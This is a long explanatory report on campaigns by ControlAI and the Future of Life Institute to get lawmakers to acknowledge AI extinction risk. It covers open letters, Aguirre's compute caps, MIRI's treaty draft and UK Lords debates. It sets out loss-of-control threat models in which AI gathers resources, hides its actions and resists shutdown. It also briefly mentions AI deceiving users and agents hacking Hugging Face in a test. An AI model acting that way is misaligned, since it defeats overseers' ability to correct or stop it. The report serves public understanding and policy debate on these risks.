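# ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the campaigns to get officials to acknowledge AI extinction risk

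## Who the campaigners are and what they want officials to say

Several advocacy groups want lawmakers and public figures to acknowledge what campaigners call extinction risk, the chance that advanced artificial intelligence leads to the death of all humans. Two organisations do much of this work. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes open letters and gathers signatures from scientists and other public figures. ControlAI meets lawmakers one at a time and asks them to put their names to a short text. Both worry most about superintelligence, AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

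### The two organisations

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is older and much richer than ControlAI. Five people founded it in 2014, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, and FLI's *Our people* page lists the same five as its board. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, is the chair. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, is president and chief executive. The others are Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Victoria Krakovna. The page also lists 38 staff, 20 of them in policy roles that cover bodies from US state legislatures to the United Nations. FLI has offices in California, Brussels, London and Washington.

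Elon Musk paid for FLI's first grants to AI safety researchers. FLI now lives on a very large gift made in 2021 by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values the gift at $665.8 million in cryptocurrency, and FLI sold about $500 million worth, according to COINTURK NEWS. In 2025 FLI spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach, according to its *Finances* page. It takes no money from governments or AI companies, and says that Buterin has no part in its decisions. Buterin agrees, and has added that his gift doesn't mean he endorses everything FLI advocates, as EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* recounts. He has also said that FLI's early plans covered biosecurity and nuclear threats as well as AI, and that after the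 gift it turned towards cultural influence and political activity. Because its largest donor cannot steer the campaigns and its endowment is so large, FLI has little need to win anyone's approval before it runs them.

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in October 2023 and runs it. It has close ties to Conjecture, a for-profit AI safety company in London. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) lists Miotti as affiliated with both. The EA Forum names three founders of Conjecture, two of whom now work with ControlAI. Connor Leahy is its US director, and Gabriel Alfour is an author of its strategy. ControlAI had fewer than 15 people in 2025. It works in the UK, the US, Canada and Germany, and as of March 2026 it had one employee in Canada and one in Germany. In Britain it is a non-profit company but not a registered charity. In the US it is a 501(c)(4), a kind of non-profit that can lobby without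 the limits that apply to charities. Its donors there get no tax deduction.

Its donors are harder to trace. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Tallinn as a backer, but the Bundestag lobby register lists ControlAI's main source of funds only as gifts. Tallinn also sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, according to SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn* profile. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, which covers grants from Tallinn's money, lists just over $1 million for that center and its action fund but nothing for ControlAI, so his support for ControlAI probably came by another route or in another year. One donor has links to all three organisations, which matters when one of them cites another as support.

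ControlAI wants to be much bigger. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate the chance of winning an international ban on superintelligence at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million. They concede these figures come mostly from gut feeling.

The two groups differ in the range of issues they cover as well as in wealth. FLI employs a head of military AI governance and a labour organiser, and its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* page covers harm to children, autonomous weapons and lost jobs alongside superintelligence. ControlAI began with short campaigns on several subjects, including deepfakes, but since the end of 2024 it has worked only on extinction risk. Miotti and colleagues now count it as a failure if staff spend time on job losses or autonomous weapons. They think a public with only a vague dislike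 of AI will settle for half-measures.

### Why they expect extinction

ControlAI's core argument, stated on its *Our Campaign* page, is that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than humans. The fuller argument is that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, which ControlAI thinks could arrive before 2030, without a reliable way to set its goals. Engineers train such a system rather than writing its goals line by line, and they cannot reliably tell from the result what it will pursue. If the goals come out even slightly wrong, a capable system still has reason to gather resources and avoid interference, because both help with almost any goal, and it may have reason to hide what it is doing. If it also beats people at planning, persuasion and hacking, they can no longer direct, correct or shut it down, which campaigners call loss of control. Extinction could follow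 without any malice, for example if the system put the land and energy that people depend on to some other use.

Many experts dispute how likely this is, when it would happen, or both. Some doubt that today's methods lead to superintelligence at all, some place it decades away, and some expect engineers to solve the control problem as they go. ControlAI's reply does not depend on the odds of disaster. Miotti and colleagues argue that experts have many conflicting ideas about how to build superintelligence safely, and that the only thing most of them can agree on is that it will not kill anyone if nobody builds it. That is true, but a government considering a ban would also have to weigh how likely disaster is and what would be lost under a ban, and this agreement doesn't help it judge either.

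### The sentence of May 2023

Later campaigns rely heavily on a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", along with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers on that scale. The hundreds of researchers and public figures who signed it included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The third Turing laureate, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign and has long called such fears overblown.

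The sentence is short enough for people who disagree about nearly everything else to sign, and it contains no probability, date or policy. Campaigners sometimes overstate it. The headline of ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* page says that top experts consider the extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The signatories agreed only that the two dangers belong on the same list of priorities, not that they are equally large.

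Still, a warning from the people who build AI is probably the best evidence to show a sceptical politician. Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, writes in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026) that he shares this warning more often than any other evidence, but he complains that it is getting old and that its signatories have been less explicit since. Most of the lawmakers ControlAI met had never heard of it.

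### Acknowledge, regulate, prohibit

Campaigners and journalists often treat three separate requests as one. Acknowledging the risk means saying publicly that AI could cause human extinction, which does not commit the speaker to any policy. Binding regulation places legal duties on AI developers, such as safety tests or licences, and can allow development to continue. Prohibition bans building a kind of AI, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. A pause, by contrast, halts some development for a fixed time.

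| Text | Acknowledge | Regulate | Prohibit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's pause letter, March 2023 | Warns of loss of control | Yes, plus a pause of at least six months | No |
| Center for AI Safety sentence, May 2023 | Yes | No | No |
| Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, March 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, including some AGI |
| FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Yes | No | Yes, until conditions are met |
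| ControlAI's campaign statement for UK parliamentarians | Yes, by citing experts | Yes | No |
| ControlAI's own policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows need care because ControlAI is behind both. Its *Campaign Statement* has three paragraphs. The first reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority. The second praises specialised AI and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third asks the British government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", a reference to the Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto. A parliamentarian can sign the statement and still oppose a ban on superintelligence. Strictly, signatories need not hold a view on extinction themselves, only accept that eminent people have expressed one. ControlAI's website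 nonetheless displays its count of supporters, more than 125 UK lawmakers by August 2026, a little below a call to prohibit superintelligence. The count measures support for regulation and concern about superintelligence, not support for a ban.

Supporters of prohibition disagree about when a ban should end. In his endorsement of ControlAI, Aguirre supports a ban until superintelligence is safe, controllable and wanted by the public. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would also hold back development until it can proceed safely. ControlAI leaves open whether anyone should ever build superintelligence.

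They also disagree about what to ban. ControlAI has defined superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", and elsewhere as systems smarter than all of humanity combined. Neither definition would be easy for a court to apply. In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban with a much lower threshold. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would cover systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, as well as any system able to disempower humanity. The first part is close to what most people call AGI, so the ban would apply much earlier in AI's development than ControlAI's wording suggests. Some opponents of AI would rather stop new data centres. ControlAI rejects that approach in *Datacenter Bans or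 AI Deregulation?*, arguing that companies could build abroad or find other routes to superintelligence, and that foreign rivals would carry on.

### Why the campaigners want it said in public

ControlAI's reasoning starts with the ministers and officials who would have to negotiate a treaty. Miotti and colleagues argue that these people seldom take bold positions on their own, that they respond to what they hear from colleagues, advisers, legislators, voters and the press, and that they ignore demands from one small faction. So they need to hear the warning from many of these sources at once.

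An MP who fears superintelligence may keep quiet because colleagues might laugh, while some of those colleagues keep quiet for the same reason. The remedy is to make the concern common knowledge, so that everyone knows about it and knows that others know too. Then nobody fears being alone in voicing it. Each name on a public list makes the next one a little easier to get.

Outsiders can also check a signature. ControlAI models its work on a sales funnel, in which staff contact lawmakers, brief them, ask for a signature and count the results at each stage. Miotti and colleagues write that a new graduate can take such a number and "make it go up", with no danger of fooling themselves about progress. That last claim seems too confident, because staff who chase signatures will get better at collecting them whether or not lawmakers then do anything. Miotti and colleagues partly admit this when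 they write that politicians do not much care that a scientist once signed a single statement, since someone who really feared the end of humanity would keep talking about it. The same applies to a politician who signs once. ControlAI has since added a more demanding measure, the number of lawmakers' speeches, articles and interviews that mention extinction risk or preventing superintelligence after a briefing. In the UK that number was 21 when they wrote, compared with roughly 110 signatures.

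One commenter on Alfour's essay distinguished "fake" political acts, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money. The commenter argued that information might be enough to bring about the first kind, but that the second takes persuasion. Alfour replied that the goal is a sequence of publicly verifiable acts, each harder and more important than the last. On that view, a signature is a first step, and the campaign should be judged by whether harder steps follow.

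A deeper disagreement is over what stands in the way. ControlAI thinks it is mostly ignorance, since almost nobody wants to die and lawmakers come round once someone explains the danger. A critic of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a forum version of the same funding plan, objected that this treats politics as correcting mistakes when it may be a conflict between competing interests. ControlAI's own account partly supports this objection, since Miotti and colleagues acknowledge that a ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages, and that reluctant countries might need expensive inducements or penalties. People can agree that extinction would be terrible and still fight over what a ban would require, especially if they think the risk is small.

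ControlAI has pursued a strategy called the Direct Institutional Plan since March 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes two steps. The first is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. These policies would ban deliberately developing superintelligence, ban precursors such as automated AI research, require companies to show before running a system that it will not use forbidden capabilities, and require licences for advanced AI. The second step is to inform everyone relevant in the democratic process, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists, and persuade them to take a public position on those policies. National laws would come first and an international agreement later. Anyone may carry out the plan in their own country without joining ControlAI.

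ControlAI's openness about extinction risk is deliberate. Its *Designing the DIP* accuses much of the AI safety community of discussing the risk among themselves for a decade while playing it down to governments and the public. It also criticises placing trusted people inside AI companies and government, arguing that this shuts citizens out of the decision.

### Timeline

- March 2023: FLI publishes its open letter calling for a pause.
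- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes its one-sentence statement.
- October 2023: Andrea Miotti founds ControlAI.
- November 2024: ControlAI begins to brief UK parliamentarians about superintelligence.
- March 2025: Aguirre publishes *Keep the Future Human*, and ControlAI launches the Direct Institutional Plan.
- October 2025: FLI publishes its Statement on Superintelligence.
- December 2025: ControlAI's list of UK supporters passes 100.
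- January 2026: The House of Lords holds two debates on extinction risk and superintelligence.
- March 2026: A ControlAI supporter proposes an amendment on superintelligence to a UK cybersecurity bill, as Andrea Miotti (2026) notes.
- June 2026: Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, makes the case for a treaty.
- August 2026: ControlAI counts more than 125 UK lawmakers and more than 30 Canadian ones as supporters.

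## Writing a public demand: the pause letter, Keep the Future Human and the 2025 statement

Anyone drafting a public demand for a halt to AI has to decide what should stop, for how long, what would allow it to restart, and who should sign. Since 2023, FLI and its president, Anthony Aguirre, have answered these questions differently in the pause letter, Keep the Future Human and the Statement on Superintelligence. Most of the differences arise because precise demands are easier to enforce but harder to get people to sign.

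### The pause letter

FLI published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. FLI asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Companies could keep selling what they had already built. During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety rules, while developers helped governments set up regulators, audits and liability for harm. FLI set no conditions for ending the pause, so a lab could have waited six months and resumed training.

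Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bengio and the Berkeley AI researcher Stuart Russell signed the letter. Its page shows 31,810 signatures, but other counts from 2023 exceed 50,000. FLI vets names before publishing them, and some early ones were malicious fakes, which may explain the difference.

No major company paused. Hurst reported in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments* that Meta and Anthropic both released new models within the six months. Politicians took more notice. A US Senate hearing cited the letter, and the European Parliament sent a formal reply. Looking back after a year in *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) listed government actions that included a US executive order on AI, a declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit, and the EU's AI Act. It is hard to tell how much the letter contributed to any of these, because the EU had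 been working on its law since 2021 and ChatGPT had already put AI on the agenda. In FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the psychologist Gary Marcus, who signed the letter, complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action".

Tegmark said afterwards that he had not expected companies to stop. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses, plus nearly all the early ones linked to MIT. They sent 143 emails and got 37 responses, including 21 interviews. Everyone who responded thought AI development was moving too fast, but almost nobody had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Many worried more about misinformation, lost jobs or the power of a few companies. Moshe Vardi, a computer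 scientist at Rice University, signed the letter although he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read all of it.

They signed anyway because they wanted to give cautious companies cover, push regulators to act or get the public to pay attention. Only about a quarter of the people contacted took part, and MIT is overrepresented, so the proportions may not hold for all signatories. But even a few cases like Vardi's show that people can sign a letter without believing what it says. Struckman and Kupiec quote one signatory, Benjamin Rosman, as saying that people weigh up a document like this and sign if they agree on average. That seems a reasonable way to decide, but it makes a signature weak evidence that the signer believes any particular sentence.

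Outside critics were harsher. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, whose 2021 paper on language models is the first work the letter cites, objected that FLI was exaggerating what AI could do and neglecting the harm it was already causing. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI replied that AI already competed with people at many tasks and that leading labs openly aimed for AGI, though it allowed that it might be wrong about how soon AGI would come. On present harms, it said that people can work on both problems and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act. The charge of exaggeration looks weaker now. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, an incident that Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, cites as a sign that companies have lost control of their products.

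The complaint about enforcement was stronger, because the letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI suggested measuring power by the amount of computation in a training run, but gave no number. It cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on rules for experiments with recombinant DNA after halting some of them, but those biologists had far less money at stake than AI companies do. FLI's arguments about timing also conflict, because it said six months was too short for rivals to catch up but conceded that the governance work would take longer. A six-month pause would have harmed companies little, but it would have ended before that work was done.

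A demand with a deadline can also fail in public. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he did not sign the pause letter but was glad of it at the time, and now thinks he was wrong to welcome it. He believes that it weakened the Center for AI Safety's statement two months later, and that opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, as if all such people had wanted a pause in 2023.

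### Keep the Future Human

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gave the numbers that the pause letter lacked. Aguirre could be specific because he didn't need co-signers for an essay.

He thinks the worst danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. An autonomous system acts with little oversight, a general one handles many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, and an intelligent one is good at what it does. People can usually manage a system that lacks one of these. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures very well but does nothing else. A self-driving car acts alone, but only on the road. An expert chatbot that only answers questions leaves the decisions to its user. A system with all three can take over whole jobs instead of helping people do them. Those jobs include AI research, so it could also help build a much stronger system.

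Aguirre does not believe anyone could control a superintelligence. He compares a person in charge of one to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to obey the fern, the fern could not follow what the company was doing. AI companies hope to keep control by using each generation of AI to align the next. Aguirre replies that the fern might charm a small child, who writes instructions for an older child, and so on up to the chief executive, by which point the fern's wishes would have almost no influence. This assumes that some of the original intent is lost at every step, which the companies dispute. Aguirre does allow that someone might one day build a general system with provable safety properties, using methods quite unlike today's.

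His main proposal is to limit computing power, because governments can count it. He would cap the training of any system at 10²⁷ operations and its running speed at 10²⁰ operations per second, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the training cap is about 50 times higher. A system running at the maximum speed would reach the training cap in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

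Aguirre counts all the computation behind an AI system's output, including its training and its own earlier work, back to the last point where a person made a significant change. An agent working alone at full speed would therefore reach the cap within 116 days, or sooner if its training had already used part of the allowance.

No training run had reached the cap of 10²⁷ operations when Aguirre wrote in March 2025. Companies rarely publish these totals, but the largest runs of 2026 have probably reached the cap or come close, so it would probably now interrupt work in progress. By Aguirre's conversion, about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10²⁰ operations per second. They could reach the cap in 116 days at that speed, or in most of a year at the efficiency of real training runs, and leading companies now have larger clusters of faster chips.

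The cap would also need regular tightening. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If the same held for the most capable systems, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁶ in two and a half years. He would let an international agency lower the cap to keep up. The halt has no end date, but the agency could raise the cap once developers could offer something close to a proof of safety.

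Enforcement would rely on the small number of companies that make AI chips. Large clusters would need regular permission from a remote overseer to keep running, using security features like those that let owners lock stolen phones. The US would begin alone by ordering companies to stop any training run above the cap. It would then negotiate with China and others, and could lift the halt if they refused to follow.

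Aguirre proposes regulating systems below the caps according to how many of the three properties they have. In his scheme, a safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on use |
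| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | Safety case that guarantees limited risk, with an off-switch nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre would change liability law first, because such rules take years to pass. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm, whether or not they were at fault, and executives could face criminal charges in the worst cases of negligence. Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. This might well make companies more careful about disasters they would survive, but it would do much less to prevent extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Aguirre agrees that liability cannot replace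 regulation.

Aguirre would instead build "Tool AI", meaning systems that stay under human control because they lack at least one of the three properties or have all of them only to a limited degree. He argues that such tools could deliver nearly everything people want from AI, including new medicines and faster science. But a tool may not stay one, because engineers can turn a chatbot into an agent by adding fairly simple software, and companies have strong commercial reasons to do so. Aguirre anticipates this by counting a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. That definition puts many of today's most capable chatbots in tier 3, which leaves less room for Tool AI than he suggests.

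In a later essay, *Control Inversion*, Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it to the people who built them. If he is right, a country or company would not gain power by winning the race to superintelligence.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The next text, FLI's short *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that companies can build it safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". FLI released it on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirms this date, although the page for FLI's press release is dated March 2026.

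Both conditions have to hold, so neither scientists nor the public could approve superintelligence without the other. The statement also avoids the pause letter's weakness, which was having to guess in advance how long the safety work would take. The prohibition applies to something that does not yet exist, so people who like and use today's AI can sign.

Bengio and Hinton signed the 2025 statement, as did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. So did Prince Harry and Meghan, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls it the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed too, according to FLI's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.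 The heads of the first three companies had all signed the Center's 2023 sentence on extinction, but they were not among the signatories at launch. Calling for a ban on the company's main project is much harder for a chief executive than calling a risk a priority.

The highest count, 134,015 signatures, appears on FLI's website. The statement's separate site has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. FLI does not explain the difference, but the lower number may be older.

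Signatories read the sentence differently. In Hardin's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, while Tegmark says that experts want to ban superintelligence. Both readings fit the text, which probably helped to attract signatures, but a minister who wanted to act on it would have to choose one.

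### Could a government enforce it?

Critics objected that nobody could turn the statement into law because its terms are undefined. That is only partly true of "superintelligence", which the preamble describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin uses "most" instead of "essentially all", which sets a noticeably lower bar. The bigger problem is that an inspector could apply either version only to a finished system, and by then the ban would have failed.

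Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, called the statement counterproductive. In Mowshowitz's account of the exchange, Ball argued that any real version of the policy would need a global body with essentially unchecked power, which few people would enjoy signing up to. Tegmark answered that campaigners rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The blogger Scott Alexander added that a vague statement of values can come first and specific plans later. Ball replied that child labour is much easier to police. Tegmark and Alexander seem right that it is reasonable to call for a rule before anyone can write it. But an inspector can check a child's age, and nobody has a comparable test for an AI system still in training.

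The most detailed published attempt at such a rule comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* responds directly to the statement's demand. MIRI's researchers would limit computing power rather than try to detect superintelligence. They would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit a thousand times lower than Aguirre's, and monitor runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The US and China would lead the coalition and check on each other independently, with intelligence agencies helping to find hidden chips. Because better algorithms could get round a limit on computing power, the agreement would also restrict some AI research.

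They set the limit so low because nobody knows how much computation would make a system dangerous, and setting it too high could be disastrous. But DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both already public in 2025, had each used at least four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on that scale. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, expected that any reasonable version of it would barely affect AI development for the next few years, but MIRI's version would immediately halt most work on leading models. So a prohibition can be made enforceable, but this one would cover far more than superintelligence, and some signatories would surely object.

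Ball's fear of unchecked power has some basis too. MIRI's researchers admit that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the current race creates more. They also accept that the plan would give up useful AI and the US lead, and that it does not yet have the political support it needs. Still, a coalition in which rival powers inspect each other would face more checks than a single body that answers to nobody.

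The phrase "scientific consensus" is harder to defend. FLI does not say which scientists count, how many must agree or who would decide. MIRI's researchers think the necessary safety work could take decades. With a few prominent holdouts on either side, politicians could argue indefinitely over whether a consensus existed. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology has ever met both conditions. Ball said he would have kept quiet if FLI had simply called for never building superintelligence, because he thought it was the wait for proof of safety that would block ordinary research. That surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement and had assumed FLI added the conditions to win over people like Ball.

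*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) offers some evidence against another objection, that people as different as Bannon and Rice can agree on one sentence and nothing else. Its politically mixed backers include trade unions, Christian groups, FLI and ControlAI. It repeats the call for a prohibition and adds more concrete demands, which Ekō reproduces on its petition page *Say No To Reckless AI*. For example, powerful systems must have off-switches, and companies must not design AI to copy itself, resist shutdown or improve itself without human involvement. These are still broad principles that leave plenty of detail to argue over.

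Recent demands have moved back towards things that governments could act on now. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including senior executives, asked Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown. In September Aguirre called on every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, bar unsafe companies from its market and halt the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Inspectors could look for recursive self-improvement today, without waiting to see whether a system turns out to be superintelligent. But AI already helps engineers build its successors, and Aguirre has not said how much of this help should be allowed.

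## Persuading lawmakers one at a time: ControlAI in the UK Parliament

FLI publishes demands for anyone to sign, while ControlAI appeals directly to lawmakers. It has taken this work furthest in Britain.

### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI's staff began with no contacts in Parliament, so they wrote to parliamentarians to ask for meetings. In these meetings, held in person or online, they explain why experts fear extinction and why nobody knows how to control superintelligence. Many lawmakers are surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to. The staff give every party the same account and have found that a lawmaker's background affects the conversation more than party does.

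The advisers end briefings by asking for a signature on the campaign statement. Later they ask signatories to speak about the risk in public, and then to use their powers in Parliament, for example by calling a debate or proposing an amendment. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to say that someone could go home very aware of the risk and still not know what to do. The advisers now bring up practical steps earlier.

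### What a signature commits a lawmaker to

The first of the campaign statement's four sentences only reports the experts' warning, so even someone who thinks the experts are wrong could honestly sign it. The second praises specialised AI for science and medicine, which is easy for lawmakers to support and helps them avoid the charge of opposing technology.

The third is the boldest, because signatories of ControlAI's text agree that superintelligent systems "would", not just could, compromise national and global security, but the text doesn't mention extinction or define superintelligence. Labour MPs can sign the fourth, on binding regulation, out of loyalty to their manifesto, and opposition members can sign it to embarrass ministers who have not delivered.

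A signatory therefore backs some kind of binding regulation and lets ControlAI display their name and face, but does not commit to a particular law, deadline, vote or ban. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who signed, blurred this distinction in January 2026 when he told the House of Lords that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign and then listed its proposals, starting with a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence. The text they signed does not include that ban.

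Early on, ControlAI showed the statement to several MPs and parliamentary staffers, who all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word because leading experts describe the risk that way, and its staff did not think it was their place to soften the warning. They would have changed a minor detail after a few bad reactions, but they wanted much more evidence before dropping a central part of the message.

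The prediction was wrong, though the wording probably helped. Lawmakers can much more easily defend saying that other people have warned of extinction than giving the warning themselves. Some signatories have since given it in their own words, but far fewer than have signed.

### How many signatures the meetings explain

The fullest figures come from lgonza and a co-author, who belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded. They declare this conflict of interest, and much of their data comes from ControlAI. They report that by 5 May 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and gained 125 signatories. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff members worked on UK briefings. Of the politicians who did not support the campaign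 before their meeting, 48.5% later signed.

At that rate, 160 meetings, each with a different unconvinced lawmaker, would produce about 78 signatures, leaving 47 unexplained. The true number from meetings may be lower, because the 160 include a briefing for the Prime Minister's office and probably some people who already agreed. It is unlikely to be much higher, because Andrea Miotti counted 279 lawmakers briefed in all countries by March 2026, more than 100 of them in Canada and Germany. That leaves fewer than 180 in the UK, who would produce about 87 signatures at the same rate.

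So roughly a third of signatories probably signed without being persuaded by a briefing. The conversion rate excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting started. Emails from the public account for few of these signatures. UK subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent over 10,000, which lgonza credits with only five to ten signatures. Other signatories may have heard about the campaign from colleagues, as the common-knowledge theory predicts, or may have found the statement easy to sign.

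The 48.5% figure also covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the email. The rate is likely to fall as ControlAI reaches more reluctant lawmakers.

Accounts from ControlAI and its allies differ on whether the campaign began in September, November or December 2024, so the average to May 2026 could be anywhere from about six to eight signatures a month. The total has hardly moved since May. The Labour MP Alex Sobel put it at "over 125" in a July article for PoliticsHome, and ControlAI gave the same number in August. Staff may have turned to later stages of the campaign, or the lawmakers who were easiest to persuade may already have signed. Scotland and Wales held elections two days after the May count, so some of the 32 signatories outside Westminster may no longer hold seats.

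### The Lords debates of January 2026

Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, opened the first debate on 8 January and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. He went well beyond the campaign statement, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes the official record. He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and to champion an international ban.

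Other peers used the debate to raise their own concerns. Baroness Kidron, who had signed the statement, spoke mostly about Britain's dependence on American technology companies. The Green peer Baroness Bennett doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence and talked about power cuts instead. Counting debates therefore overstates how much time Parliament has spent on extinction.

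Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, led the second debate on 29 January, which was about an international moratorium, and he also thanked ControlAI. His best example was the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on research with human embryos at a time when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. Hunt argued that Britain could again set a rule before the technology arrived and then persuade other countries to follow.

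Ten peers spoke before the minister. By my reading of Parallel Parliament's transcript, five of them backed a moratorium or prohibition. Four of those five, and none of the others, were on ControlAI's list of supporters by May. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, and wanted the government to consult on requiring companies by law to open their models for safety testing. Baroness Neville-Jones liked the idea but saw no chance of it while Donald Trump was president.

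Lord Markham argued that superintelligence would take fewer resources than nuclear weapons and be easier to hide, so a one-sided moratorium would help North Korea or al-Qaeda to build it first. His claim about resources and hiding looks doubtful for now, because the most capable AI depends on huge data centres and scarce chips, as Lord Goldsmith had pointed out three weeks earlier, though better algorithms could eventually make Markham right. However, Hunt had asked for an international agreement rather than a moratorium by Britain alone.

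Ministers revealed little about the government's plans. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), Lord Leong told the first debate that the government preferred to regulate most AI at the point of use, through existing rules for each sector. Clement-Jones asked whether this gave developers of general AI a free pass. Leong replied that the government was still deciding at which level to regulate, and that he personally doubted a single AI bill could cover everything. In the second debate, Baroness Lloyd declined to speculate about legislation and did not say whether Britain would seek a moratorium. Neither minister used the word "extinction" in reply, although Fairfax's first request was for the government to acknowledge that risk.

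They did accept that the technology might arrive soon. According to Parallel Parliament, Leong told Baroness Berger, another signatory, on 3 February that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030.

### From a kill switch to a ban

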